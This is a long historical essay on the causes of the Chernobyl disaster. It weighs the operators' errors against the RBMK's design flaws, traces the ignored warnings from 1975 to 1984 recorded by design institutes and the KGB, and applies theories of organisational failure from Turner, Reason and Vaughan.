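The 700 MW(th) charge was the most unfair. Shcherbina had told the Politburo in July that a regulation was "now" in place requiring staff to shut down the reactor if its power fell to that level. In August, Soviet experts told the IAEA group that the staff had broken such a rule in April. By then, two of the men at the controls on the night of the accident, the shift foreman Alexander Akimov and the reactor operator Leonid Toptunov, were dead.

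The verdict on emergency cooling is less certain. One set of instructions let the chief engineer switch off the system's automatic start, but the plant's operating procedures required the system to be ready whenever the cooling circuit was above 100°C. Steinberg's commission therefore counted the blocked system as a violation, along with the low ORM, the water-level setting and the excessive flow in some pumps. Of the four, it thought only the low ORM had contributed to the accident.

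### The operating margin

INSAG-1 said that a computer printout showed the operator, just before the test, that his operating reactivity margin was half the permitted minimum, and that he should have shut the reactor down at once. By 1992 INSAG thought he had probably known that the margin was shrinking, but not the figure. The plant's procedures did not include the margin among the important quantities to control at every power level, or mention that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

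In a 1991 article in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov admitted that the staff had overlooked the fall below 15 rods. He said they had not taken the limit lightly, because losing control of the power distribution could itself cause a major accident. But he blamed the instruments, which needed about five minutes for each measurement and were useless while conditions were changing. He also argued that if a low margin could destroy the reactor, the safety rules required the designers to provide an alarm and an automatic shutdown for it.

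In a second article for Nuclear Engineering International, in 1995, he tried to measure the staff's share of the blame. The rules let the margin fall to 15 rods and it had fallen to about 8, so the operators had "7 rods on their conscience". A complete loss of water added reactivity, and a Soviet physicist had calculated that a change of 25 rods altered the amount added by 0.5 percentage points. Seven rods would therefore account for 0.14 points, compared with the 2.5 to 3 per cent the reactor already had.

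This calculation covers only one of the missing rods' two effects. Their absence made little difference to the void coefficient, but by NIKIET's own figures it could make a scram increase reactivity at first instead of weakly reducing it. Dyatlov replied that this second effect came entirely from the rods' faulty design, and that no arrangement of properly designed rods could have made a shutdown dangerous.

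### Changing the test on the spot

The IAEA group still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". It was hardest on the decision to run the test at 200 MW(th) instead of the planned 700 to 1,000, and it called the unapproved changes to the test the most reprehensible of the operators' actions. The group wrote that when the staff could not restore the planned power, they "did not stop and think" but altered the test to suit the existing conditions.

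Dyatlov replied that the planned power level had nothing to do with safety. He said he had written the test programme and chosen 700 MW(th) because he expected to check the main safety valves beforehand, each of which could release 725 tonnes of steam an hour. He said 200 MW(th) was enough for the turbine test and no rule prohibited it. He also denied that the reactor had been unable to reach a higher power.

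His reply was about the number, but the group had objected to how the staff made the decision. The reactor was in a condition that nobody had planned or analysed, and the man who wanted the test done had also approved the change. Pausing for outside review would have been right whatever the rules permitted, though it might not have saved the reactor. Both Dyatlov and Steinberg's commission thought that by the time the test began, an ordinary shutdown could have set off the explosion.

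The more important decision came at about 00:30, when the power had collapsed to 30 MW(th) and the staff began withdrawing rods to raise it again. The instructions were contradictory. They allowed the staff to raise the power again after a partial reduction, but required a margin of 30 to 50 rods, depending on the earlier power level, before a restart after a short shutdown. The procedures defined a shutdown as a fall to zero power but did not specify which measure of power to use. The neutron instrument read zero, but the heat output was above zero. Steinberg's commission considered this episode important but could not decide whether the staff had acted correctly.

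### Who accepted the new account

INSAG-7 shifted most of the emphasis from the operators to the reactor's design and the system that had approved it. It listed a plant well below the safety standards of its day, inadequate analysis and independent review, poor exchange of information, and a regulator too weak to resist the pressure for production. It applied the word "reprehensible" to the designers as well, because people had long known about the flaw in the rods without correcting it. But it said it was not retracting INSAG-1, and it still treated the human factor as a major element in the accident.

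Dyatlov thought this was still unjust. In 1991 he had called the design "the sole reason" for the accident, and in 1995 he accused the group of repeating its first verdict because it felt bound by that verdict, though he praised the facts in the two Soviet studies. His claim about the design is too strong if it means that nothing the staff did contributed, since he accepted that they had missed the fall in the margin. It is easier to defend as a claim about responsibility. He argued that operators will always make mistakes, and that a reactor that met the Soviet rules would at worst have shut down without damage.

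Steinberg took much the same view in his interview. He thought that most of the operators' mistakes played no part in causing the accident, and that the designers had known about the void coefficient and done practically nothing about it.

Opinion within the design institutes was divided. In 1991 their directors signed the working group's study in Annex II, and Steinberg thought it agreed with his own commission on the main points. A. K. Kalugin, whom the commission cited as a representative of the Scientific Manager, wrote in 1990 that the first lesson of Chernobyl was that safety "cannot be based on instructions". V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute had gone further in 1987 and blamed the scale of the accident on scientific managers who did not understand how steam affected the core.

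Others at the institutes went on blaming the operators. Steinberg described articles by employees of the design organisations as full of grievance and "endless accusations", and said that none of these employees had ever apologised. Although he was their opponent, he conceded that some of the accusations might be justified. The staff had broken the most important operating limit, but the designers had not told them the reason for it or given them a practical way to monitor it.

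### Why the first version lasted

The 1986 account reached the public while the world was paying attention. By 1992 most people had lost interest in Chernobyl, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and INSAG-7 circulated mainly among specialists. Steinberg asked who outside the industry would notice a new IAEA document.

The first explanation, that operators broke the rules, was also easier to grasp. The case against the design requires some reactor physics and leads to a conclusion that sounds absurd. Steinberg compared it to a car that accelerates when the driver brakes and switches off the engine.

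The Soviet account also suited Western nuclear professionals. Michael Long, who interviewed Steinberg, wrote that they had to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen at home. They stressed the differences between the RBMK and their own reactors, but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. The IAEA group never fully withdrew that emphasis, so a writer who wants to blame the operators can still quote INSAG-7.

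## What warnings came before the accident, and who received them?

The case against the RBMK's designers depends on what they knew before April 1986. Their earliest serious evidence of danger came from the Leningrad nuclear power plant, which had the first full-size RBMK and, unlike the later stations, belonged to the designers' own ministry.

### The Leningrad accident of 1975

Historians have had to reconstruct the 1975 Leningrad accident mostly from memoirs. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) relies mainly on the account of Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer who was on the shift.

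On the night of 29–30 November 1975, the operators of unit 1 were taking one of its two turbines out of service for repairs and had lowered the reactor to half power. An operator mistakenly disconnected the generator that was still running at full load. The automatic protection stopped the turbine and then the reactor, and xenon began to accumulate in the fuel.

The deputy shift supervisor ordered his staff to get the turbine back into service as fast as possible. By the time they restarted the reactor, the operating reactivity margin (ORM) had fallen below the limit in the regulations, to fewer than 8 rods. The senior reactor engineer, Mikhail Karrask, had to withdraw almost all the manual rods. Even then, he revived the chain reaction only in a small region around fuel channel 13-33, because xenon suppressed it everywhere else. As he raised the power, the load on the fuel in that region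 exceeded its limit and the cladding failed. An alarm indicated moisture in the graphite, and Karrask pressed AZ-5.

Channel 13-33 had burst, and staff later had to remove nearly 100 leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody warned the people who lived nearby.

Much of this happened again at Chernobyl, where the reactor ran at half power for a long time, xenon built up in the core, hardly any control rods were left in it, and the operators were determined to continue. At Leningrad, though, the emergency shutdown worked. Karrask later claimed that he and his colleagues had saved the country from a disaster on Chernobyl's scale. Abakumov thought the physics of that core made such a disaster impossible, because the rods could not have set off a large enough surge of steam. He also accused Karrask of adjusting the signals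 from detectors beside the core to get around the protection against uneven power. Investigators from NIKIET, the RBMK's Chief Design Engineer, found the same manipulation.

The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. Steinberg's commission found this unconvincing because six months later the ministry was asking whether the RBMK's emergency shutdown was fast enough. It reasoned that a defect in a single channel was unlikely to have prompted that question.

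The ministry kept the details from the people who would run the next RBMKs. Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl who was training at Leningrad, went to the control room the next day and asked to see the shift log. According to Yusov and colleagues, he could not read it because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with Ministry of Power employees. The Ministry of Power had no part in the investigation and could not see its papers. On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the technical design of units 3 and 4 at Chernobyl.

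The Leningrad accident led to some changes. Later RBMKs had more control rods and a system that regulated power locally within the core, and the regulations set the minimum ORM at 15 rods. This limit, which Chernobyl's staff broke in 1986, seems to have come from the Leningrad accident, but the staff had not learned the reason for it. The IAEA group judged that the lessons had prompted "at most only very limited" changes to the design and operating practice. It noted that some specialists regard Leningrad as a precursor, a smaller event that exposes the weakness behind a later accident.

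### What the designers put on paper, 1976–1980

After the Leningrad accident, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building set up a commission to refine the RBMK's safety rules. A resolution of 5–6 May 1976 lists the problems the commission faced. If a pipe broke and the cooling water turned to steam, the void effect would add reactivity, and the emergency shutdown would have to remove it faster than it built up. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's Scientific Manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody built one before 1986. The commission recommended that NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute jointly review the institute's calculations, do more of their own, and determine whether the existing system was adequate.

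The Chernobyl plant's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, concludes that the main causes of the disaster "have been named ten years before the accident". This is true of two of them, the void coefficient and the slow shutdown. As Steinberg's commission described it, the resolution did not mention that the control rods could add reactivity.

NIKIET addressed that problem in proposal No. 264, dated 22 February 1977. The proposal concerned the short control rods that entered the core from below, which stayed in place during an emergency shutdown while the other rods came down. NIKIET proposed driving the short rods up into the bottom of the core at the same time, so that their absorbers would cancel the reactivity that the descending graphite displacers added there. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl's unit 4, never received this change. NIKIET also proposed an experimental rod with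 a longer link between absorber and displacer and a 7-metre absorber, enough to cover the core's full height, but nothing came of that proposal.

Steinberg's commission described proposal No. 264 in a single sentence, so it is hard to tell how large an effect NIKIET expected in 1977. Most accounts say the positive scram effect came to light in 1983, but by then the designers had been proposing remedies for almost seven years.

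In 1980 NIKIET completed a study of how reactivity changed in Chernobyl's reactors when their operating conditions changed. Several of its findings describe the state of unit 4 on the night of the accident:

| NIKIET's finding in 1980 | Unit 4 on 26 April 1986 |
|---|---|
| Faster flow of water through the channels makes the reactor less stable | Eight main pumps were running instead of the usual six |
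| A lower ORM shifts almost all the reactivity coefficients in the positive direction | The margin was about 8 rods |
| The more the fuel has burned, the more positive the overall coefficient becomes | The fuel was well used, and one extra absorber remained |
| At low power, the peak can exceed ten times the average | The reactor was at 6 per cent of full power |

NIKIET also found that a control rod near such a peak could have tens of times the effect of a rod far from it. A count of equivalent rods would then be of little use in predicting the effect of a shutdown.

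The study shows that the designers knew in 1980 that a low reactivity margin made the void coefficient worse, but the operators still did not know this in 1986. The designers used this knowledge in the safety analysis for Chernobyl's planned units 5 and 6, and both institutes approved the safety report for those units in 1983. Yet the report let the chief engineer authorise running below the normal margin for up to three days and prohibited operation only below 10 rods, a laxer limit than the 15 rods already in force at unit 4.

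### The fuel failure at Chernobyl in 1982

On 9 September 1982, a fuel channel burst in Chernobyl's unit 1 at about 20 per cent of full power while staff were restarting the reactor after a major overhaul.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, tracked the consequences in secret reports that became steadily more alarming. Major General Vakulenko, the head of its Kiev branch, sent the first to Moscow and the Ukrainian KGB the next day. In *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop* (1982), he wrote that water had wetted some of the graphite, that replacing the channel would take five days, and that the plant's rooms were not highly contaminated. A senior officer wrote on it that he wanted daily reports.

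Tykhyy's *From Archives of VUChK-GPU-NKVD-KGB* summarizes the later warnings, from documents that Ukraine's security service published in 2001. On 13 September the KGB reported that steam and water had washed away part of the graphite and carried fuel into the hole. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, and its chief engineer still maintained that the fuel's casing was intact and that there was no contamination. The next day the KGB reported heavy contamination inside the building, with about 3.6 roentgens an hour in some rooms, and radioactive particles escaping through the ventilation stack.

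Two groups of specialists measured the fallout and disagreed about how dangerous it was. A commission from the nuclear industry traced contamination for 5 kilometres to the south-west and 14 to the north-east, but said that levels had returned to normal by 25 October and that nobody needed protection. Scientists from the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences found "hot" particles near a village 5 kilometres away. The particles had hundreds of times the permissible radioactivity, and the scientists thought such particles could cause serious or even fatal harm.

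On 5 November the KGB sent a top-secret report to Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the head of the Communist Party in Ukraine, saying that there was no panic and no rumours. The plant's managers had covered contaminated asphalt and concrete with soil and leaves. A KGB document that Ukraine released for the disaster's 35th anniversary described measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors" (Rappler, 2021).

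A KGB report of October 1984 attributed the burst to overheating, because too little cooling water had reached the channel. More than 200 tonnes of water had soaked into the graphite. The IAEA group listed this accident and the one at Leningrad among the events that had exposed major weaknesses in the RBMK. It gave less warning than the Leningrad accident of the faults that destroyed unit 4, because neither the void coefficient nor the control rods appear to have caused it. But it did show, three and a half years before the disaster at unit 4, how the plant's managers would describe an accident in its first days.

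### Tests of a safety feature that did not work

In 1976, NIKIET proposed the turbine rundown system that unit 4's staff were testing in 1986. Engineers tried it at Chernobyl's unit 3 in 1982, with the firm Dontekhenergo and representatives of Gidroproekt. The slowing turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough, and the engineers concluded that the generator's voltage regulation needed improving.

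The testers tried modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. The test programmes became more demanding, with the turbine powering one main pump on each side of the reactor in 1982 and 1984, and two on each side from 1985. From 1984 they also required staff to close off the emergency core cooling system. The April 1986 test was the fourth in the series, and the earlier ones had not damaged a reactor.

These results were a warning about a missing safety feature, but they gave no direct evidence that the reactor was unstable. Unit 4 entered service the year after engineers saw the system fail in a neighboring unit, and then ran for over two years without proven emergency power for its pumps.

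The plant's managers also did not have to tell anyone who might have noticed that danger. Steinberg's commission thought that NIKIET, the Kurchatov Institute, Gidroproekt and the regulator should all have approved tests of this kind, but the regulations did not require their approval.

### The discovery of 1983

In November and December 1983, specialists were starting up two new reactors, Chernobyl's unit 4 and unit 1 at Ignalina in Soviet Lithuania. The Ignalina reactor was an RBMK-1500, a more powerful version of Chernobyl's design. Before a new reactor produces power, physicists move each control rod and measure its effect on the chain reaction. In these tests, they found that some rods increased reactivity as they started down from their top position.

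The commissions in charge of the reactor start-ups proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully raise, redesigning the rods so that no water remained beneath the graphite, and cooling the rod channels with a thin film of water instead of filling them.

The Kurchatov Institute saw the danger most clearly. In a letter of 23 December 1983, it described what happens when a reactor's power falls to half, for instance because one of its turbines has stopped. Xenon accumulates and uses up the operating margin, and the power becomes unevenly distributed over the height of the core, with a peak up to 1.9 times the average. The institute warned that an emergency shutdown at that point "may lead to the introduction of positive reactivity". It added that a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations".

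The institute's example closely matches unit 4's long period at half power on 25 April 1986, but not the later drop to 6 per cent. It also began with a routine event, since turbines stopped fairly often and one had been out of service in the same way at Leningrad in 1975.

The Kurchatov Institute proposed redesigning the control rods and using their measured effects to analyse how the reactor would behave in accidents. Until that was done, it wanted the regulations to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods. Steinberg's commission believed these steps might have prevented the disaster.

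### NIKIET's reply

NIKIET wrote to other organisations and the RBMK plants on 2 February 1984. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the accident, has published an English translation of the letter. The sender's code belongs to NIKIET, and NIKIET's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, signed the letter, although the site presents it as a note from Ignalina's operators. Its date and main proposal match those of the letter that Steinberg's commission cited.

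The increases that NIKIET reported were small:

| Rods moved down from the top | Largest increase in reactivity |
|---|---|
| Manual control rods, moved individually | 0.01 β |
| Four automatic control rods | 0.03 β |
| All 24 emergency rods together | 0.03 β |

Physicists had seen slightly smaller increases at Chernobyl's units 3 and 4. The 24 emergency rods had added only about a thirtieth of what would make a reactor prompt critical. NIKIET explained that the effect appeared only when rods started from the very top and the power was concentrated low in the core. It argued that in practice a few dozen rods were always partway in, and these would outweigh the others. NIKIET wrote in its letter that nobody had ever observed an increase when all the rods dropped together. It called the effect "a known phenomenon" and said decisions about it had already been made.

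This reassurance had two weaknesses. First, the measurements came from new reactors, before the void coefficient had become strongly positive. In a well-used core, steam could greatly amplify the same small increase. Second, the argument about dozens of partly inserted rods failed in the case the Kurchatov Institute had described six weeks earlier, in which xenon forced the operators to pull those rods out.

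The claim that nobody had seen an increase during a full shutdown is also doubtful. In his 1987 critique, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote that alarms for high power and for a rapid rise in power had repeatedly gone off in RBMKs after an emergency shutdown began, as they did at unit 4. He blamed the Ministry of Power for not demanding a thorough investigation. Volkov was writing after the accident, and Steinberg's commission, which quoted him, did not say when or at which plants this had happened. If he was right, the effect had already occurred in operating reactors before the accident.

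NIKIET did propose several remedies for the problem, including a longer link between absorber and displacer, and rods with no displacers in film-cooled channels. The original technical project had included such channels, but the designers had dropped them for lack of testing. The "radical solution" was to shorten the core from 7 metres to 6, which would also save uranium. Staff at operating reactors had already cut the displacers off the few automatic control rods.

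The letter's mailing list included the heads of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants. Bryukhanov therefore appears to have received a description of the positive scram effect more than two years before the accident. Chornobyl NPP confirms that the managers of all RBMK plants knew of the findings, but nobody passed them on to the operators.

### The limit of 150 rods

NIKIET proposed that, until engineers could change the rods, operators of a standard RBMK should never have more than 150 rods fully withdrawn and should keep the rest at least half a metre into the core. The limit for the RBMK-1500 would be 130 rods.

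This was the right kind of rule in one respect, because it covered the positions of individual rods, which the ORM did not show. With a limit on the number of rods at the top, graphite could have pushed fewer columns of water out of the bottom of the core at once.

The limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods was far too high. Of unit 4's 211 rods, 187 entered from above, so with 150 at the top, only 37 had to be partway in. The required half a metre was also not far enough. At that depth, the graphite could still displace 0.75 metres of the original 1.25 metres of water, and the absorber had only reached the top edge of the core. Steinberg's commission concluded that a reactor could comply with the limit and still gain reactivity in its lowest 1.2 metres when all the rods moved together.

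The commission also calculated that a reactor could meet the new limit with an ORM of only 3 to 5 rods, well below the existing minimum of 15 and below even unit 4's margin just before the accident. Unit 4 might have met the limit on the night it exploded, depending on how its rods were arranged.

NIKIET never imposed even this limit, and the operating procedures did not change. The IAEA group explained that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The longer links, the film-cooled channels and the additional short rods did not go into service either.

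On 28 December 1984, a year after the start-up tests and almost eleven months after NIKIET's letter, a Soviet interdepartmental council on nuclear power approved measures to bring the existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules then in force. According to Steinberg's commission, the experts who drafted the measures ignored some of the reactor characteristics that later destroyed unit 4.

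### Inspectors and a journalist

A story about two government inspectors has weaker support. Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016), an extract from a 2006 magazine article, reports that Yevgeny Simonov and Yuri Laushkin made a special inspection of Chernobyl in 1983. They are supposed to have reported that its type of reactor was dangerous and that a serious accident would happen sooner or later. Laushkin was the inspector convicted alongside the plant's staff in 1987. He was sentenced to two years and, according to the magazine, died in prison.

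If the story is true, a court punished a man who had given a correct warning. But the article cites no inspection report and gets basic facts about the accident wrong, including a claim that the operators tried to stop the reactor by reinserting "fuel rods". An inspection in 1983 is plausible, but without the document it is uncertain what the inspectors wrote or whether they identified any of the faults that mattered.

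The same article repeats the historian David Marples's claim that scientists at the Kurchatov Institute criticised the RBMK in the early 1970s, and that the authorities dismissed at least one official for pointing out its defects. It also mentions Lyubov Kovalevska, a journalist who described flaws in the plant's construction in a Ukrainian literary weekly in the spring of 1986. Her article was one of the few public warnings, but it was about building work.

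### What the KGB reported

The KGB's papers are better evidence because its officers wrote them before the accident. LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026) reports that the KGB had 17 agents and 58 informants at the plant. Ukraine has since opened many of the files, and its security service, the SSU, says a second published volume has 229 documents from the early 1970s to November 1986. The published documents are still a selection, and Tykhyy cautions that the SSU itself chose those in the 2001 volume, so they may not give the whole picture.

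Most of the early reports are about poor construction. The Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019) lists two from 1973 on breaches of building rules. Another, the KGB's *About violations in the construction of the Chernobyl atomic energy station* (1978), went to Vakulenko in Kiev that December.

Two months later the complaints reached the Communist Party's Central Committee. In *Shortcomings in the Construction of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1979), Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman and later the Soviet leader, reported that builders had departed from the plans for unit 2 in ways that "might lead to failures and accidents". Columns in the machine hall were up to 100 millimetres out of line. A construction manager had ordered his workers to backfill the foundations even though the waterproofing was damaged, which could let in groundwater and allow radioactive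 material to escape. In nine months of 1978, 170 people had been injured at work.

Andropov sent this "for purposes of information" and requested no action. The Central Committee's machine-building department still followed up with its own report on 23 March 1979, which is listed in an *Undated list of reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*. In Ukraine, Shcherbytsky telegraphed the Soviet minister of power to propose another inspection commission. LB.ua found no sign that these exchanges made the plant safer.

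Reports from the 1980s deal more with equipment. In October 1981 the Kiev KGB counted 29 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl since 1977. The KGB blamed staff for eight and technical faults for the rest, and described the relays and logic circuits of the control-rod system as unreliable. The matter had been raised several times with Gidroproekt and with Soyuzatomenergo, the Ministry of Power's nuclear division, without result.

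The most striking warning came from a KGB officer in Moscow, Samoilov. On 20 May 1983, his *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983) described Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the country's most dangerous nuclear plants, in a passage that someone underlined. He thought the danger was that an ageing main pipe might break and drain the cooling water in 10 to 25 seconds. The older units at these plants had no system for flooding the core in such an emergency, and builders could not practically add a protective shell around an RBMK reactor.

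Samoilov was right about which reactors were dangerous, but he was worried about a different accident. His list of units without emergency flooding included Chernobyl's units 1 and 2. Unit 4, then nearing completion, had an emergency cooling system, but it made no difference on the night of the explosion. A protective shell might have reduced the radioactive release, although Steinberg's commission said nobody had done enough research to tell.

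In 1984 KGB officers reported crumbling concrete at units 3 and 4 and gaps at pipe joints. They also asked specialists to assess the reactors' reliability. A report that October on the plant's "main engineering and technical faults" concluded that a break in a pipe wider than 300 millimetres at units 1 or 2 would contaminate the area. It also found that cooling of the main pumps fell about 39 per cent short of the norm. The KGB had officially notified the plant's management in August and recommended repairs, but nothing had happened by October. Gidroproekt, the design institute, also knew of the faults and was repeating them in units 5 and 6.

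These papers show that the party, the KGB and the plant's managers knew Chernobyl was badly built and had unreliable equipment. They do not show that the KGB knew why unit 4 would explode, and none of the reports described here mentions the positive scram effect or the danger of a low margin. According to the Wilson Center, the KGB chairman's order of 30 August 1986 criticised local officers for failing to inform the central command about problems at the plant.

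The documents that did describe unit 4's fatal weaknesses were those of the institutes that had designed it.

| Date | Warning | Who knew | Proposed remedy | Result before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | Fuel channel bursts at Leningrad after a restart with few rods in the core | Designers' ministry and its institutes; Chernobyl's staff did not learn the real causes | Investigation of the reactor's safety | Some changes to rods and controls, and a minimum ORM of 15 |
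| May 1976 | Shutdown may be too slow to counter the void effect | Designers' ministry, NIKIET, Kurchatov Institute | Additional, faster shutdown system | Not built |
| February 1977 | Descending rods can add reactivity | NIKIET | Drive short rods up from below during a shutdown | Absent from most RBMKs, including unit 4 |
| 1980 | Low power, a low ORM and fast water flow make the reactor less stable | NIKIET, which used the study for units 5 and 6 | No specific remedy recorded | No warning to operators |
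| September 1982 | Fuel channel bursts at Chernobyl's unit 1 | Plant managers, KGB, Ukrainian party leadership, two scientific commissions | Repairs and decontamination | Channel replaced, accident kept secret |
| 1982–1985 | Turbine rundown cannot power the pumps for long enough | Plant, Gidroproekt, Dontekhenergo | Better voltage regulation | Unit 4 in service without a proven system |
| December 1983 | Shutdown from half power may add reactivity | Kurchatov Institute, start-up commissions | New rods, accident analysis, a limit on withdrawn rods | None adopted |
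| February 1984 | NIKIET confirms the rod effect but calls it known | RBMK plant directors, including Chernobyl's | At most 150 rods fully withdrawn, and later design changes | Limit never imposed |
| 1983, reported later | Inspectors call the reactor type dangerous | Reportedly the authorities | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1979–1984 | Poor construction, unreliable equipment, danger from broken pipes | KGB, party bodies, plant managers, Gidroproekt | Inspections and repairs | Further reports, with many faults left in place |

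## Why were the warnings not acted on, and were they clear at the time?

Secrecy is the usual explanation for why nobody acted on the RBMK reactor's known faults. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that small technical circles understood the danger, but that the Soviet authorities suppressed the information and kept it from the operators. *Chernobyl and a very modern safety culture*, published by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, also blames the authorities for not sharing what they knew about earlier accidents. A blog post, *The Soviet Union’s pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, describes an industry that had hidden accidents since its earliest days, even from its own managers and operators.

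Secrecy explains much of the failure to act on the Leningrad accident of 1975, because the designers' ministry hid the real causes from the people who would run the next RBMKs. It explains less of the inaction after February 1984, when NIKIET, the reactor's Chief Design Engineer, wrote to the RBMK plants that control rods could add reactivity as they descended. Chernobyl's director was on the mailing list. The institutes and the plant managers had the information and did almost nothing with it.

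### A reactor that Soviet factories could build

In 1967 planners considered three reactors for the Chernobyl site: an RBMK, a gas-cooled graphite reactor, and a pressurised-water VVER. According to Steinberg's commission, whose report the IAEA printed with INSAG-7, the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economics, but its equipment was the easiest to obtain. The two ministries in charge approved the gas-cooled reactor in September 1968. Nine months later they switched to the RBMK because they could get the equipment for it.

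Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that economics always prevailed when it conflicted with safety. He said the state badly needed money and wanted nuclear power so that it could export the enormous oil and gas deposits geologists had found in Siberia. He added that Soviet industry could easily make the RBMK's components but could not mass-produce the VVER's pressure vessels.

This was Steinberg's opinion, and he cited no document in which an official refused a repair to protect oil exports. His account explains why the state built RBMKs and why closing them for modification would have been unwelcome, but it does not explain why nobody told the operators what the operating reactivity margin (ORM) was for, which would have cost very little.

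The demand for electricity also affected the design of the shutdown system. RBMK plants were meant to supply a large share of the power on their grids, so NIKIET rejected the usual principle of dropping the rods quickly at any emergency signal. It planned a complete shutdown only if the plant lost all power. In other accidents, the system would lower the reactor's power in a controlled way and keep the plant running. Steinberg's commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the grid.

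The commission found the same priority in staff incentives and penalties, which at most plants encouraged operators to choose planned output over safety when the two conflicted. The commission thought this habit of reaching the goal at all costs had influenced Chernobyl's staff when their test ran into difficulties.

The British psychologist James Reason (1990) argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that production tends to win conflicts with safety in any industry. Spending on output has fairly certain results that managers see quickly, while the best result of spending on safety is that no accident happens. The RBMK's designers could have seen each year without a disaster after 1975 as evidence that the reactor was good enough.

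### Nobody outside could insist

NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's Scientific Manager, developed the reactor, approved its safety reports and decided which of its faults needed correcting. Until 1984, the nuclear regulator was a division of their ministry. Steinberg's commission did not consider it independent even after that, because it still belonged to the state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity.

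The institutes had found the design's main faults themselves, without the independent review that the IAEA group believed would "surely" have revealed them. A regulator with real powers could have demanded calculations of what those faults might do, and kept the reactors under restrictions until it had them. No Soviet body outside the institutes could do this.

Specialists at the institutes apparently believed that the conditions in which the control rods' fault mattered "would never occur", as the IAEA group put it, but Unit 4's staff created them in almost every detail.

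The belief was easier to hold because nobody had calculated what the rods would do in a well-used core full of xenon. The tiny increases that physicists measured in 1983 came from new reactors. Calculating the effect in a used core required three-dimensional computer models of the neutrons and the cooling water together. Soviet computing was badly outdated, and such models became available only shortly before the accident. The commission concluded that the designers knew about the reactor's dangerous properties but had never estimated how bad the consequences could be.

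V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute blamed his own institute's managers for doing too few studies of the core and for disregarding discrepancies between the results of different methods. The designers knew that the control rods could increase reactivity when they were meant to reduce it, but not by how much. That uncertainty was a good reason to investigate, and the institute itself had asked for a careful analysis in December 1983.

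### Years of incubation

Sociologists and psychologists have developed several theories about disasters with long histories of warnings. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, published one of the first in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), after studying the reports of public inquiries. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out the stages of his theory. People start with accepted beliefs about a hazard and take precautions to match. During an "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then a single event shows that the beliefs were wrong, and the disaster follows at once. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs.

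Turner gave several reasons why people miss the contradictory events: they hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, struggle to handle complicated information, let precautions lapse or go out of date, and are reluctant to fear the worst. He also described "decoys", problems that draw attention away from a larger one. A good example from the RBMK is the official finding that a manufacturing defect had burst the fuel channel at Leningrad, which gave investigators something to fix other than the reactor.

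Turner's model fits the decade before Chernobyl well, except on the most important point. He limited incubation to events that people fail to notice or misunderstand, but the Kurchatov Institute understood the danger of the rods and described it in a letter. Elsewhere, Turner wrote that powerful organisations decide which hazards count and which precautions are necessary, which fits the letter better. NIKIET called the rod effect "a known phenomenon", and nobody had the standing to contradict it.

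Reason's theory is similar. He separated active failures, which are errors by people at the controls that do immediate harm, from latent failures, which designers, managers and regulators leave in a system long before anything goes wrong. He compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", microbes that live harmlessly in a body until other conditions bring on disease. In support, he cited an American nuclear industry analysis that identified 387 root causes for 180 events reported in 1983 and 1984. Reason attributed only about 8 per cent of these causes to operators, but that figure appears to include only failures to follow procedures, so the operators' true share may have been larger.

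James Reason published "The Chernobyl errors" in 1987, when the Soviet account given in Vienna was still the main source. In a later chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he recalled that the accident had first interested him in why people deliberately break rules. He sorted the human failures into mistakes by the people who planned the test, one serious slip by an operator who let the power fall too far, and a series of deliberate violations. He thought the operators were in a "double bind" because their task was beyond their experience and they could not complete it without breaking rules.

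The chapter repeats the charge that the operators shut down one safety system after another, although the IAEA group had found in 1992 that the rules allowed or required much of this. The correction supports Reason's theory, since it moves more of the blame from the operators to the designers. But his remark that nobody could have predicted how the causes would combine is harder to defend, because the Kurchatov Institute had predicted a large part of the combination.

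James Reason wrote that the idea of latent failures would be useless for prevention if people could identify them only after an accident. Engineers had identified two of the RBMK's latent failures before the 1986 accident, describing its slow shutdown in 1976 and the fault in its rods in 1977.

A third theory is that people get used to a fault they have noticed. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed it by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next decision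 easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly believed they were following the rules.

Much the same happened with the RBMK's void coefficient. Steinberg's commission found that nobody had adequately analysed the gap between its design value and the measured ones, and the plants ran with whatever value they had. If Volkov was right that alarms for rising power had repeatedly sounded after emergency shutdowns, that would be a second example. Vaughan could trace NASA's decisions through detailed records and interviews, but the evidence for NIKIET is a few letters and technical studies, so its gradual acceptance of the risk is a plausible inference.

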